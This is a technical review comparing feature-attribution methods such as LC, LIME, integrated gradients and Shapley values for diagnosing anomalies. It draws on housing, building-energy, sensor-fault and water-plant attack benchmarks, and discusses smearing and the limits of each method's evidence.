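In Boston, the most anomalous district was cheap for its number of rooms. Every method except the Z-score gave the most weight to the average number of rooms and the share of lower-status residents. LIME's score was positive for rooms and negative for lower-status residents, in line with the general trend in house prices. LC's scores had the opposite signs. With about half a standard deviation fewer rooms, the district would have been typical for its price.

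Idé and Abe offer two interpretations of this result. A buyer might see a bargain, with more rooms and fewer poor neighbours than the price suggests. A developer might suspect that the model has not properly learned how these two variables affect prices. Idé and Abe acknowledge that one cannot tell from the scores which interpretation is correct.

The most anomalous California district had an unusually low median income and unusually many people per household, and the Z-score flagged both. LC, LIME, IG, EIG and the Shapley value all gave household size almost no attribution, which Idé and Abe explain by its weak relation to house values. If changing an input barely moves the prediction, that input cannot account for a deviation. This is a good argument against relying on the Z-score, but it is not a reason to prefer LC to the deviation-agnostic methods, which gave the same result.

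LC gave its largest score to income. The score was positive, so income was too low for such a high house value.

Idé and Abe also used GPA to find one joint explanation for the three most anomalous California districts. Latitude got a clearly negative score, meaning that the districts' high house values would have been less unusual further south. Such a correction may be impossible, like LC's days that are part Thursday and part Saturday, because California's coast runs south-east and moving a coastal district due south can put it in the Pacific.

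### A change that the deviation did not cause

In the second most anomalous Boston district, the one with a nearly average number of rooms, the Shapley and EIG scores for rooms were almost zero, while LC, LIME and IG all gave rooms a large score. The choice of method therefore changed the diagnosis, but accounting for the deviation was not the reason, because LIME and IG ignore it too. The scores differed because EIG and the Shapley value average over baselines above and below the test point, and the contributions from the two sides largely cancel out.

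The score for rooms varied by more than its own size across samples of 100 districts and was still unstable with samples of 200, so Idé and Abe conclude that it is not trustworthy. But any score close to zero varies a lot relative to its size, and using all of the roughly 400 training districts as background would make the sampling error about half as large as with 100. In the first version of the Boston test, Idé and colleagues reported that the three largest Shapley scores varied by 35.3 per cent of their mean, which is more worrying because these scores were not close to zero.

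Long found a similar weakness in flow data from the English river gauge that Budhathoki and colleagues had studied. SHAP values were close to Long's own scores, which measure distance from the most common outcome, for five of ten high flows in the summer of 2020, but differed considerably for the other five. SHAP became unstable when two of the upstream rivers were near their average flow. The third river was the largest contributor throughout. These results are evidence about using averages as a point of comparison, so they don't show whether including the deviation helps.

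### Why the sign changes more easily than the ranking

The diabetes and Boston results fit the formula for LC in a linear model with only the squared penalty, where the deviation determines only the sign and overall size of the scores. LC's scores have the same pattern as LIME's when the outcome is above the prediction, and the same pattern with the signs reversed when it is below.

Idé and Abe themselves remark that LC looks like LIME with the opposite sign on the diabetes data and for the second Boston district. In both cases the outcome was below the prediction.

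The absolute penalty alters this a little by removing weak scores. For f = 2a + b, with σ = 1 and both penalty strengths at 0.5, LC gives:

| Deviation | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|
| −4 | −1.55 | −0.27 |
| 2 | 0.78 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.55 | 0.27 |
| 8 | 3.00 | 1.00 |

Variable b drops out when the deviation is small, but it never overtakes a.

So for a linear model, an engineer who has LIME's slopes and knows the deviation can rank the variables as LC does and give them the right signs. The obvious comparison method is LIME's slopes multiplied by the deviation, but Idé and Abe didn't include it. Without it, we can't tell how much of LC's advantage comes from its search for a correction and how much from using the sign of the deviation.

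Curvature can change the ranking. In a curved model, LC's scores are proportional to the slopes at the corrected point, which may differ from those at the test point. Take f = a² + 3b at a = 1, b = 0, where the prediction is 1. The slopes are 2 for a and 3 for b, so LIME ranks b first whatever the outcome. With a very weak squared penalty, LC gives:

| Observed outcome | Score of a | Score of b |
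|---|---|---|
| 6.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| −1.81 | −0.33 | −0.75 |

With LC, the deviation affects the diagnosis. For the high outcome, LC increases a to 2, where its slope is 4, so a becomes the more effective variable to change and ranks first. For the low outcome, LC reduces a, which lowers its slope, so b ranks first by a wider margin. For outcomes above the prediction, a overtakes b only when the deviation exceeds 2.75.

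The ranking generally changes if the slopes differ substantially between the test point and the corrected point. This is more likely when the deviation is large or the model curves sharply. The models in these tests were nonlinear, but Idé and Abe estimated slopes for both LC and LIME using wide steps, which smooth out finer curves. LC reduced the number of rooms by only half a standard deviation, less than a typical step, so it is not surprising that LC and LIME often identified the same variables.

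### How closely the methods agree

To go beyond single examples, Idé and Abe took the five most anomalous cases from each public dataset and measured how closely each method's scores matched LC's. The table gives three of their measures for three of the methods:

| Data | Method | Rank correlation | Top quarter | Signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | LIME | 0.59 | 80% | 68% |
| Boston | Shapley | 0.61 | 67% | 86% |
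| Boston | Z-score | 0.18 | 27% | 74% |
| California | LIME | 0.93 | 100% | 48% |
| California | Shapley | 0.67 | 80% | 66% |
| California | Z-score | 0.16 | 30% | 66% |
| Diabetes | LIME | 0.78 | 90% | 85% |
| Diabetes | Shapley | 0.66 | 80% | 65% |
| Diabetes | Z-score | −0.09 | 20% | 65% |

Spearman's rank correlation is 1 if two methods rank the variables in the same order, ignoring the signs of the scores. "Top quarter" is the share of LC's highest-scoring quarter of variables (two or three per case) that are also in the other method's top quarter. "Signs" is the share of all variables whose scores from the two methods do not have opposite signs.

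The table measures each method's agreement with LC, not its accuracy. If LC identified the wrong variable, a method that identified the same one would still get a perfect score. The sample is also small, with 15 cases, and Idé and Abe had adjusted LC's penalties on the housing data so that its scores were about as concentrated on a few variables as IG's.

Choosing variables at random would match between a fifth and a quarter of LC's top variables. The Z-score matches about that many, while LIME and the Shapley value match far more. LC's rankings are fairly close to those of LIME and the Shapley value by the standard of existing methods, which often agree less with each other. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a comparison of six methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

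Idé and Abe themselves conclude that the older methods are useful for selecting important variables. They say that about 20 to 30 per cent of cases are still not consistent, which they call a natural consequence of LC being sensitive to the deviation. That may be so, but they would need to show that LIME and the Shapley value agree with each other better than either agrees with LC. The 2026 comparison suggests that methods that all ignore the deviation can disagree just as much.

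The figures for signs are the least informative, because Idé and Abe count the signs as matching whenever LC gives a variable a score of zero, and LC's penalty produces many zeros. This helps explain how the Z-score can match 65 to 74 per cent of the signs without using the model. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) measures sign agreement only among the top-ranked variables, which seems more sensible because the sign of a tiny score hardly matters.

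### A second set of figures

In the GPA paper, Idé and Abe repeated the test on the same three datasets with GPA as the yardstick. GPA and LC agreed well with each other, on 80 to 100 per cent of the top variables and 92 to 100 per cent of the signs. One would therefore expect LIME to match GPA about as well as it had matched LC. It did not:

| Data | Top quarter, against LC | Top quarter, against GPA | Signs, against LC | Signs, against GPA |
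|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | 80% | 27% | 68% | 71% |
| California | 100% | 90% | 48% | 95% |
| Diabetes | 90% | 60% | 85% | 62% |

On the Boston data, LIME's agreement with the top variables fell to about chance level. The two papers used different penalty settings, and possibly different cases, so the benchmark is not the only thing that changed. But if the results depend this much on such details, five cases per dataset are too few to say precisely how often the methods agree.

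The California results also count against the idea that methods agree because they are sensitive to the deviation. IG and the Shapley value, which don't depend on the deviation, matched all of GPA's top variables, while LC, which does, matched 80 per cent.

The 48 per cent for LIME's signs on California is especially hard to explain. In the most anomalous district, LC raised income to account for a high house value. House values generally rise with income, so LIME's slope for income should be positive too. In a linear model, all of LC's non-zero signs would match LIME's. The 95 per cent in the GPA paper is close to full agreement, but the 48 per cent is far below it and varied little among the five districts. Strong curvature might be responsible, as might a different selection of districts or a mistake in one of the papers. The published results do not show which explanation is right, so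 it would be unwise to rely on the lower figure as evidence that accounting for the deviation reverses the direction of many scores.

### What happened in the office building

The office building is the only one of these tests where the researchers could check an explanation against something outside the data. Idé and Abe computed one LC correction per day from the 24 hourly readings. Around Thursday 19 October, the time of day and the yes-or-no variables for Saturday and Sunday had the highest scores. Idé and Abe took this to mean that the building's power use on those days had looked more like a weekend's. Their interpretation fits the holiday that the tool had no information about.

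Idé and Abe report that the professionals highly appreciated such insights. However, Idé and Abe interviewed ten professionals at the start of the project, about which kinds of explanation would be most useful, and the professionals prioritized the uncertainty of forecasts and the diagnosis of past anomalies. The paper does not state how many people judged the results at the end, or whether anyone compared LC's explanation with another method's without knowing which was which. The experts' preferences also determined how many variables LC highlighted. The holiday is confirmed and the experts' approval is encouraging, but this was not a controlled test of whether LC leads to better diagnoses.

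It is also unclear how much the deviation contributed to this diagnosis. Idé and Abe plotted the squared size of LC's corrections, which removes their signs, so a reversal of signs like the one in the diabetes and Boston data could not have helped. LC's scores stood out because they rose on the anomalous days while LIME's repeated their weekly pattern, but the anomaly detector had already identified those days. The useful new information was the choice of variables, and Idé and Abe do not report which variables LIME ranked highest on 19 October.

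If LIME also gave high scores to the weekend variables, it presumably did so every Thursday, so nobody would have had a reason to notice them on this particular Thursday. LC highlights them only when there is something to explain, which is useful to a building manager who has no access to the model. An engineer could probably have reached the same conclusion by comparing that day's hourly power use with an ordinary Sunday's.

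## Can the scores identify the faulty variable?

Idé and Abe's tests could not show whether any method identifies the faulty variable, which an engineer needs to know when deciding which sensor to replace. Testing this requires cases with a known fault, and the simplest are small examples that we construct ourselves.

### One broken sensor

Suppose the model f = 3a + b describes a system whose normal state is a = 0 and b = 0, with an outcome y = 0. The sensor for b then reads 3 too high, so the readings are a = 0, b = 3 and y = 0. The model predicts 3, so the deviation is −3.

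IG with the normal state as its baseline gives scores of (0, 3), which correctly point to b. LC finds the smallest correction that brings the prediction down to 0. With a very weak squared penalty it gives (−0.9, −0.3), and with an absolute penalty it gives (−1, 0). Both versions wrongly point to a, whose sensor works perfectly, because a one-unit change in a moves the prediction three times as far as a one-unit change in b.

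That looks like a clear win for IG, but other faults can produce the same readings.

| What happened | Readings of a, b and y | IG | LC, squared penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor b reads 3 too high | 0, 3, 0 | (0, 3) | (−0.9, −0.3) |
| Sensor a reads 1 too high | 0, 3, 0 | (0, 3) | (−0.9, −0.3) |
| Output meter reads 3 too low | 0, 3, 0 | (0, 3) | (−0.9, −0.3) |
| Nothing is wrong, b really is 3 | 0, 3, 3 | (0, 3) | (0, 0) |
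| Sensor b is stuck at 0, b really is 3 | 0, 0, 3 | (0, 0) | (0.9, 0.3) |

The three faults at the top of the table leave identical readings, so any method that uses only the readings and the model must explain all three the same way. IG is right if sensor b failed, and LC is right if sensor a failed. Neither gives the output meter a score.

When nothing is wrong, LC correctly returns zero, but IG gives b a score of 3, the same as when its sensor was broken. IG also gives a score of zero to a sensor stuck at its baseline value, no matter how large the resulting deviation is.

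When a method identifies the faulty sensor in this example, it does so partly by luck. LC ranks a first in this model whichever sensor fails. IG ranks b first only because a happens to be at its normal value. If a were truly 2, the outcome would be 6, and the same error in sensor b would give IG scores of 6 for a and 3 for b.

Sipple's choice of baseline, the nearest normal point, does not solve the problem either. Suppose normal operation covers every combination in which y equals 3a + b, and the detector responds to the squared deviation from that relation. If the readings (a, b, y) are (0, 3, 0), the nearest normal point is about (−0.82, 2.73, 0.27). From that baseline, IG attributes 82 per cent of the anomaly to a and 9 per cent each to b and the meter reading y.

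More information can show which device is more likely to be faulty. If we know that a and b normally vary independently with a standard deviation of 1, a true b of 3 is about 90 times less probable than a true b of 0. A faulty sensor b then explains the readings much better than a broken meter, if both devices are equally prone to errors of this size. A faulty sensor a is even less likely than a broken meter, because it would require b to be 3 and a to be −1. LC does not use such information because Idé and Abe designed it for users who have no past data.

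A second sensor for b would also help. If it reads 0, the original sensor is the only one that disagrees with the rest. If it reads 3, the fault probably lies in a or the meter. But a method that checks sensors against each other has to determine which ones are correct.

### Two sensors that normally agree

*On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) studies mathematically whether Shapley values can show which sensors an attacker has tampered with. The value function v(S) is the negative log-likelihood of the readings in group S under normal operation, ignoring the other sensors. A simpler alternative is to score each sensor by its own negative log-likelihood, v(i).

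If the sensors are independent, the Shapley value of sensor i equals v(i), its score on its own. The score of a group is then the sum of its members' scores, so sensor i adds v(i) to every group it joins, and its average contribution over all orders is also v(i). The Shapley calculation evaluates every possible group, but scoring sensor i alone would give the same result.

The scores differ if the sensors are correlated. Blum and colleagues simulated two sensors with a correlation of 0.8 and an attack that added a constant to sensor 2 only. One test flagged sensor 1 as faulty if its Shapley value exceeded a threshold. As this constant grew, the probability of wrongly flagging sensor 1 approached 1. The test based on v(1) did not have this problem, because v(1) does not depend on sensor 2.

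For example, suppose sensor 1 reads 0 and sensor 2 reads 5, in standard deviations from the mean. Leaving out constants, the anomaly score is 0 for sensor 1 alone, 12.5 for sensor 2 alone and 34.7 for both. The score for both is so high because sensor readings with a correlation of 0.8 rarely differ this much. Sensor 1 therefore contributes 0 if it is added first and 22.2 if it is added second, so its Shapley value is the average, 11.1. Sensor 2's Shapley value is 23.6.

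Each of these scores averages 0.5 in normal operation, so a score of 11.1 suggests a fault in sensor 1, even though that sensor reads exactly its mean. The score grows with the square of the attack's size, so a large enough attack on sensor 2 will push sensor 1's score over any fixed threshold.

The scores still rank the two sensors correctly, so an engineer can use them to tell which is more suspicious. However, an engineer who uses them to decide whether sensor 1 is faulty will get the wrong answer. That question matters whenever several sensors might have failed at once.

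But we would get the same ranking without Shapley values, by checking how far each sensor lies from its own mean. With two sensors, the difference between their Shapley values always equals v(2) − v(1), which is 12.5 here whatever the correlation. At a correlation of 0.95, for example, the scores would be 57.9 and 70.4. With three or more sensors, the two rankings can differ.

Taking the other sensor into account can also help. Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, replaced the negative log-likelihood with a stronger detector that compares how likely the readings are with and without an attack of known size on sensor 1. Sensor 2 is always healthy. They again proved that the Shapley value and the single-sensor score lead to the same decisions when the sensors are independent, but the decisions differ when the sensors are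 correlated.

Under their formula, the Shapley value of sensor 1 is the average of two scores, one based on sensor 1 alone and one based on the gap between sensor 1 and the value expected from sensor 2. We can use this to calculate error rates when the correlation is 0.8 and an attack raises sensor 1 by two standard deviations in half of all cases. The last column of the table gives the results of the same tests when sensor 1 is healthy and sensor 2 reads two standard deviations too low.

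| Test for an attack on sensor 1 | Error rate, sensor 2 healthy | Sensor 1 wrongly flagged, sensor 2 faulty |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor 1 alone | 0.159 | 0.159 |
| Shapley value | 0.058 | 0.61 |
| Gap between the sensors | 0.048 | 0.84 |

When sensor 2 is healthy, the Shapley value makes about a third as many errors as the single-sensor test. The gap between the sensors does slightly better than the Shapley value, so averaging the gap with the single-sensor score loses some accuracy. When sensor 2 is faulty, the order reverses, because the more a test depends on sensor 2, the more often it wrongly flags sensor 1 for sensor 2's error.

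When sensor 2 is healthy, the error rates are the same for a correlation of −0.8 as for 0.8, because reversing the sign of sensor 2's readings turns one case into the other. Fang and Blum conclude that the sign of the correlation matters, but their proof treats a coefficient as positive even though it is negative when the correlation is negative.

### Smearing in contribution plots

Chemical engineers had the same problem long before anyone applied Shapley values to sensors. Factories have used PCA since the early 1990s to monitor many correlated measurements. When the anomaly score rises, engineers look at a contribution plot, a bar chart that divides the score among the variables. The individual reconstruction errors that Takeishi criticised are one kind of contribution.

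Westerhuis, Gurden and Smilde (2000), in *Generalized contribution plots in multivariate statistical process monitoring*, showed how a contribution plot can mislead. They fitted PCA to 45 normal batches from an industrial process, using two temperatures and a pressure that normally move together. They then constructed a batch in which one temperature and the pressure jumped halfway through, while the other temperature followed its normal course exactly. That temperature also had large reconstruction errors, because PCA reconstructed all the variables from the same two numbers and so spread the jump across them, an effect engineers call smearing.

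The jump even produced errors in the first half of the batch, before it had happened. Westerhuis and colleagues could prevent this smearing over time by computing the errors as if the batch were still running, but they found no way to prevent smearing between variables.

Alcala and Qin proved in *Reconstruction-based Contribution for Process Monitoring* (2008) that the variable with the largest contribution can be a healthy one, no matter how large the fault is. Suppose three variables normally satisfy 0.8x₁ + 0.5x₂ + 0.33x₃ = 0, and all three should be 0. If the sensor for x₃ fails, the reconstruction errors are proportional to the coefficients. Healthy x₁ then accounts for about 64 per cent of the total squared error, x₂ for 25 per cent and the faulty x₃ for only 11 per cent. A larger fault increases all the errors but leaves these percentages unchanged.

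Alcala and Qin proposed a different score, the reconstruction-based contribution. It measures how far changing a single variable freely could lower the anomaly score. They proved that if all the healthy sensors read exactly their averages, no healthy variable can score higher than the faulty one.

This guarantee still allows ties. In the example with three variables, changing any one of them can restore the relation and remove the whole error, so all three get the same score. The same problem arises in the broken-sensor example because a single relation also links a, b and the output meter. Antwarg and colleagues had this problem too. They could use their explanations to identify the three variables in a broken relation, but not the one that had changed.

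Identifying a single faulty sensor requires at least two independent relations between the variables. Alcala and Qin's simulation had six variables driven by three hidden factors, which leaves three relations. They generated 2,000 faults of random size, each in one sensor. Among the faults detected by the squared reconstruction error, the largest traditional contribution to that error was for the right sensor in 78.3 per cent of cases, and the largest new score was for the right sensor in 90.9 per cent. With an index that also measures distance from the centre of the normal data, the figures rose to 95.3 and 97.9 per cent.

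Those results are good, but smearing still affects the sizes of the scores. Alcala and Qin warn that checking which contributions exceed their normal limits cannot identify the faulty variables, and they recommend comparing the contributions with each other instead. Blum and colleagues' example supports the same advice, because there too the ranking was right but the threshold test was wrong.

The ranking also becomes unreliable when two sensors fail together. In *Contribution plots for Statistical Process Control* (2013), Van den Kerkhof, Vanlaer and colleagues compared three kinds of contribution on a similar simulation with six variables. They showed that each kind contains a weighted sum of all the variables, including the faulty ones, and that the smearing tends to be worst between variables that normally correlate. With two faulty sensors, the traditional contributions to the squared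 reconstruction error were right in at most 7 per cent of cases, whatever the fault size. The reconstruction-based score, the best of the three for single faults, fell to second on this error.

For comparison, the study also ranked the variables by how far each lay from its own average. When two sensors failed, this ranking did better overall than every kind of contribution. For single faults, the contributions did better only when the fault was small. Van den Kerkhof and colleagues therefore advise using all the variables together to detect an anomaly, then examining them one at a time to locate it, unless the hidden factors have a clear physical meaning.

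This seems to conflict with Takeishi and Kawahara's experiments, where, with one of the detectors, scoring each variable by its own distribution did much worse than their Shapley method. The size and number of the faults probably explain the difference. They altered one variable at a time, usually by one or two standard deviations, which often leaves the value within its normal range. The fault can then be detected only from the value's relation to the other variables. A large error can be detected without the other variables, and including them mainly adds smearing.

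Van den Kerkhof and colleagues simulated only sensor errors. Faults that spread to other variables, like the chiller failure, also require causal knowledge.

Methods that look for a small set of suspect variables reduce smearing but don't eliminate it. *Structured Sparsity Modeling for Improved Multivariate Statistical Analysis based Fault Isolation* (2020) simulated a process with 15 variables and a constant error in sensor 7. The reconstruction-based score identified sensor 7 but also gave high scores to sensors 1, 2, 6 and 10. The paper cites a proof that methods with an absolute penalty, like the one in LC, cannot fully overcome smearing.

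*Statistical Process Monitoring of Functional Linear Models* (2026) still uses thresholds. It divides an anomaly score among the components of a regression model and flags every component whose contribution exceeds a high percentile of its normal values. This limits false alarms while the process is normal. But an engineer would look at the contributions after a component has changed, and the limit then no longer holds for the healthy components.

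### Attacks on water plants

Tests on real equipment need a record of where each fault occurred. The best-known source of such records is SWaT, a small but realistic water-treatment plant in Singapore, where the operators deliberately manipulated sensors, valves and pumps and noted which ones. Franco de la Peña and colleagues tested ShaTS on data from this plant.

*Attributions for ML-based ICS Anomaly Detection* (Fung, Zeng and Bauer, 2024) reports one of the broadest comparisons. It covers 156 manipulations with known locations, taken from SWaT, a water-distribution system and a simulated chemical plant. The detectors predict the next value of every variable and raise an alarm when the total error is too large. The study tests eight attribution methods, including LIME, SHAP and IG, against a ranking of the variables by prediction error.

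Fung and colleagues found that the simple ranking performed poorly on their larger set of attacks, although it had looked promising in earlier work. One study had used it to locate eight of ten SWaT attacks, and another had tested a similar approach on only two. The attribution methods did better, but only when applied to data from the start of the attack. In practice, the detectors often raised alarms immediately or much later, and scores computed at those moments were inaccurate.

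Late alarms are a problem partly because control systems react to false readings. If an attacker makes a tank look empty, the controller may open a valve, and soon the flow and the level in other tanks are abnormal too. After an attack, an analyst can go back to its start, and Fung and colleagues see more potential in this than in live diagnosis. They found that the hardest manipulations to locate were small ones of valves and other devices with a few fixed settings.

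*Conditional Attribution for Root Cause Analysis in Time-Series Anomaly Detection* (Mishra, Patil and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that compares each anomaly with similar normal periods. To score a sensor, the method finds the three normal periods in which the other sensors behaved most like they did during the anomaly. It then replaces the sensor's readings with its readings from each of those periods and measures how far the anomaly score falls on average. The table shows the average share of the manipulated devices in SWaT that appeared among each method's top three or top ten suspects. The first row shows the share expected from picking at random among the plant's 51 sensors and actuators.

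| Method | Top three | Top ten |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 0.06 | 0.20 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.055 | 0.138 |
| RCD (causal) | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| CIRCA (causal) | 0.000 | 0.300 |
| AERCA (causal) | 0.290 | 0.455 |
| ShaTS | 0.393 | 0.601 |
| Similar normal periods | 0.537 | 0.694 |

KernelSHAP did no better than chance. The new method did far better, which supports using a normal baseline close to the anomaly. Its top-three result ranged from 0.425 to 0.564 across five detectors, so an engineer who checked its top three devices would still often miss the manipulated one. Two of the causal methods never placed a manipulated device in the top three, which fits the earlier finding that causal methods can fail badly on real systems.

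Smearing may explain some of the remaining errors, because the method looks for normal periods that match the other sensors even when one of those is faulty. In the example with readings of 0 and 5, sensor 1 would normally read about 4 if sensor 2 were really at 5. Replacing the healthy 0 with 4 lowers the anomaly score by 22.2, and replacing the faulty 5 with 0 lowers it by 34.7. The faulty sensor ranks first, but the healthy sensor's score is 64 per cent of the faulty sensor's, compared with 47 per cent when using Shapley values.

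Mishra and colleagues also used MSDS, a dataset from a distributed computer system. All eight methods found every faulty variable within their top ten, probably because there were only about ten variables to rank. KernelSHAP scored 0.311 for the top three and 0.467 for the top five, which is also close to what random choice among ten variables would produce. The top-ten results therefore can't be used to judge the methods.

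Neither benchmark includes LC. They don't test it indirectly either, because their detectors monitor all the variables together and have no separate outcome y to hold fixed.

### What counts as the right answer

The same method can produce very different results on the same plant. KernelSHAP ranked the attacked device first for 29 per cent of the detected attacks in the ShaTS study, but its top-three result in Mishra and colleagues' test was 5.5 per cent. The ShaTS study used a network trained to recognise attacks and counted each detected attack once. Mishra and colleagues used detectors trained only on normal data and averaged over all anomalous time windows, so long attacks counted for more.

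Fung and colleagues count 32 attacks in SWaT, while Mishra and colleagues count 41. They also differ in how they treat attacks that manipulate several devices at once. Fung and colleagues evaluate each manipulated device separately, so if an attack involves three devices, even a perfect explanation can rank only one of them first. Mishra and colleagues give partial credit for each device found, but if four devices were manipulated, a list of three suspects can score at most 0.75.

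The labels also record what the attacker manipulated, which may not be where the anomaly is clearest in the data. Franco de la Peña and colleagues report that in a SWaT attack on a valve, MV101, both ShaTS and KernelSHAP gave their highest scores to a tank-level sensor and a flow sensor in the same part of the plant. These results count as errors, but an engineer inspecting the two sensors might soon have found the valve. When the attacker targeted pump P102, both methods identified it, ShaTS with 82.1 per cent of the total score and KernelSHAP with 11.6 per cent. In an attack on another valve, MV504, neither method identified the device, though ShaTS did point to the right part of the plant, unlike KernelSHAP.

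Sometimes the faulty quantity is missing from the data. Gravanis and colleagues simulated a disturbance in the cooling water entering a chemical reactor's heat exchanger. IG and SHAP identified the same three variables as most important, all of which describe the reactor's temperature or its cooling. The simulated plant has no sensor for the temperature of the incoming water, so neither method could do much better than identify the immediate effects of that temperature.

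Here the methods agreed and were close to the cause, but when the cause is unknown, agreement is weak evidence that they are right. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared scores from SHAP, IG and other methods for a language model's internal features with the effects of changing those features directly. Methods that agreed were no more likely to match the measured effects. The scores located an artificially inserted signal well above chance but failed to locate deletions, much as IG misses a sensor stuck at its baseline value.
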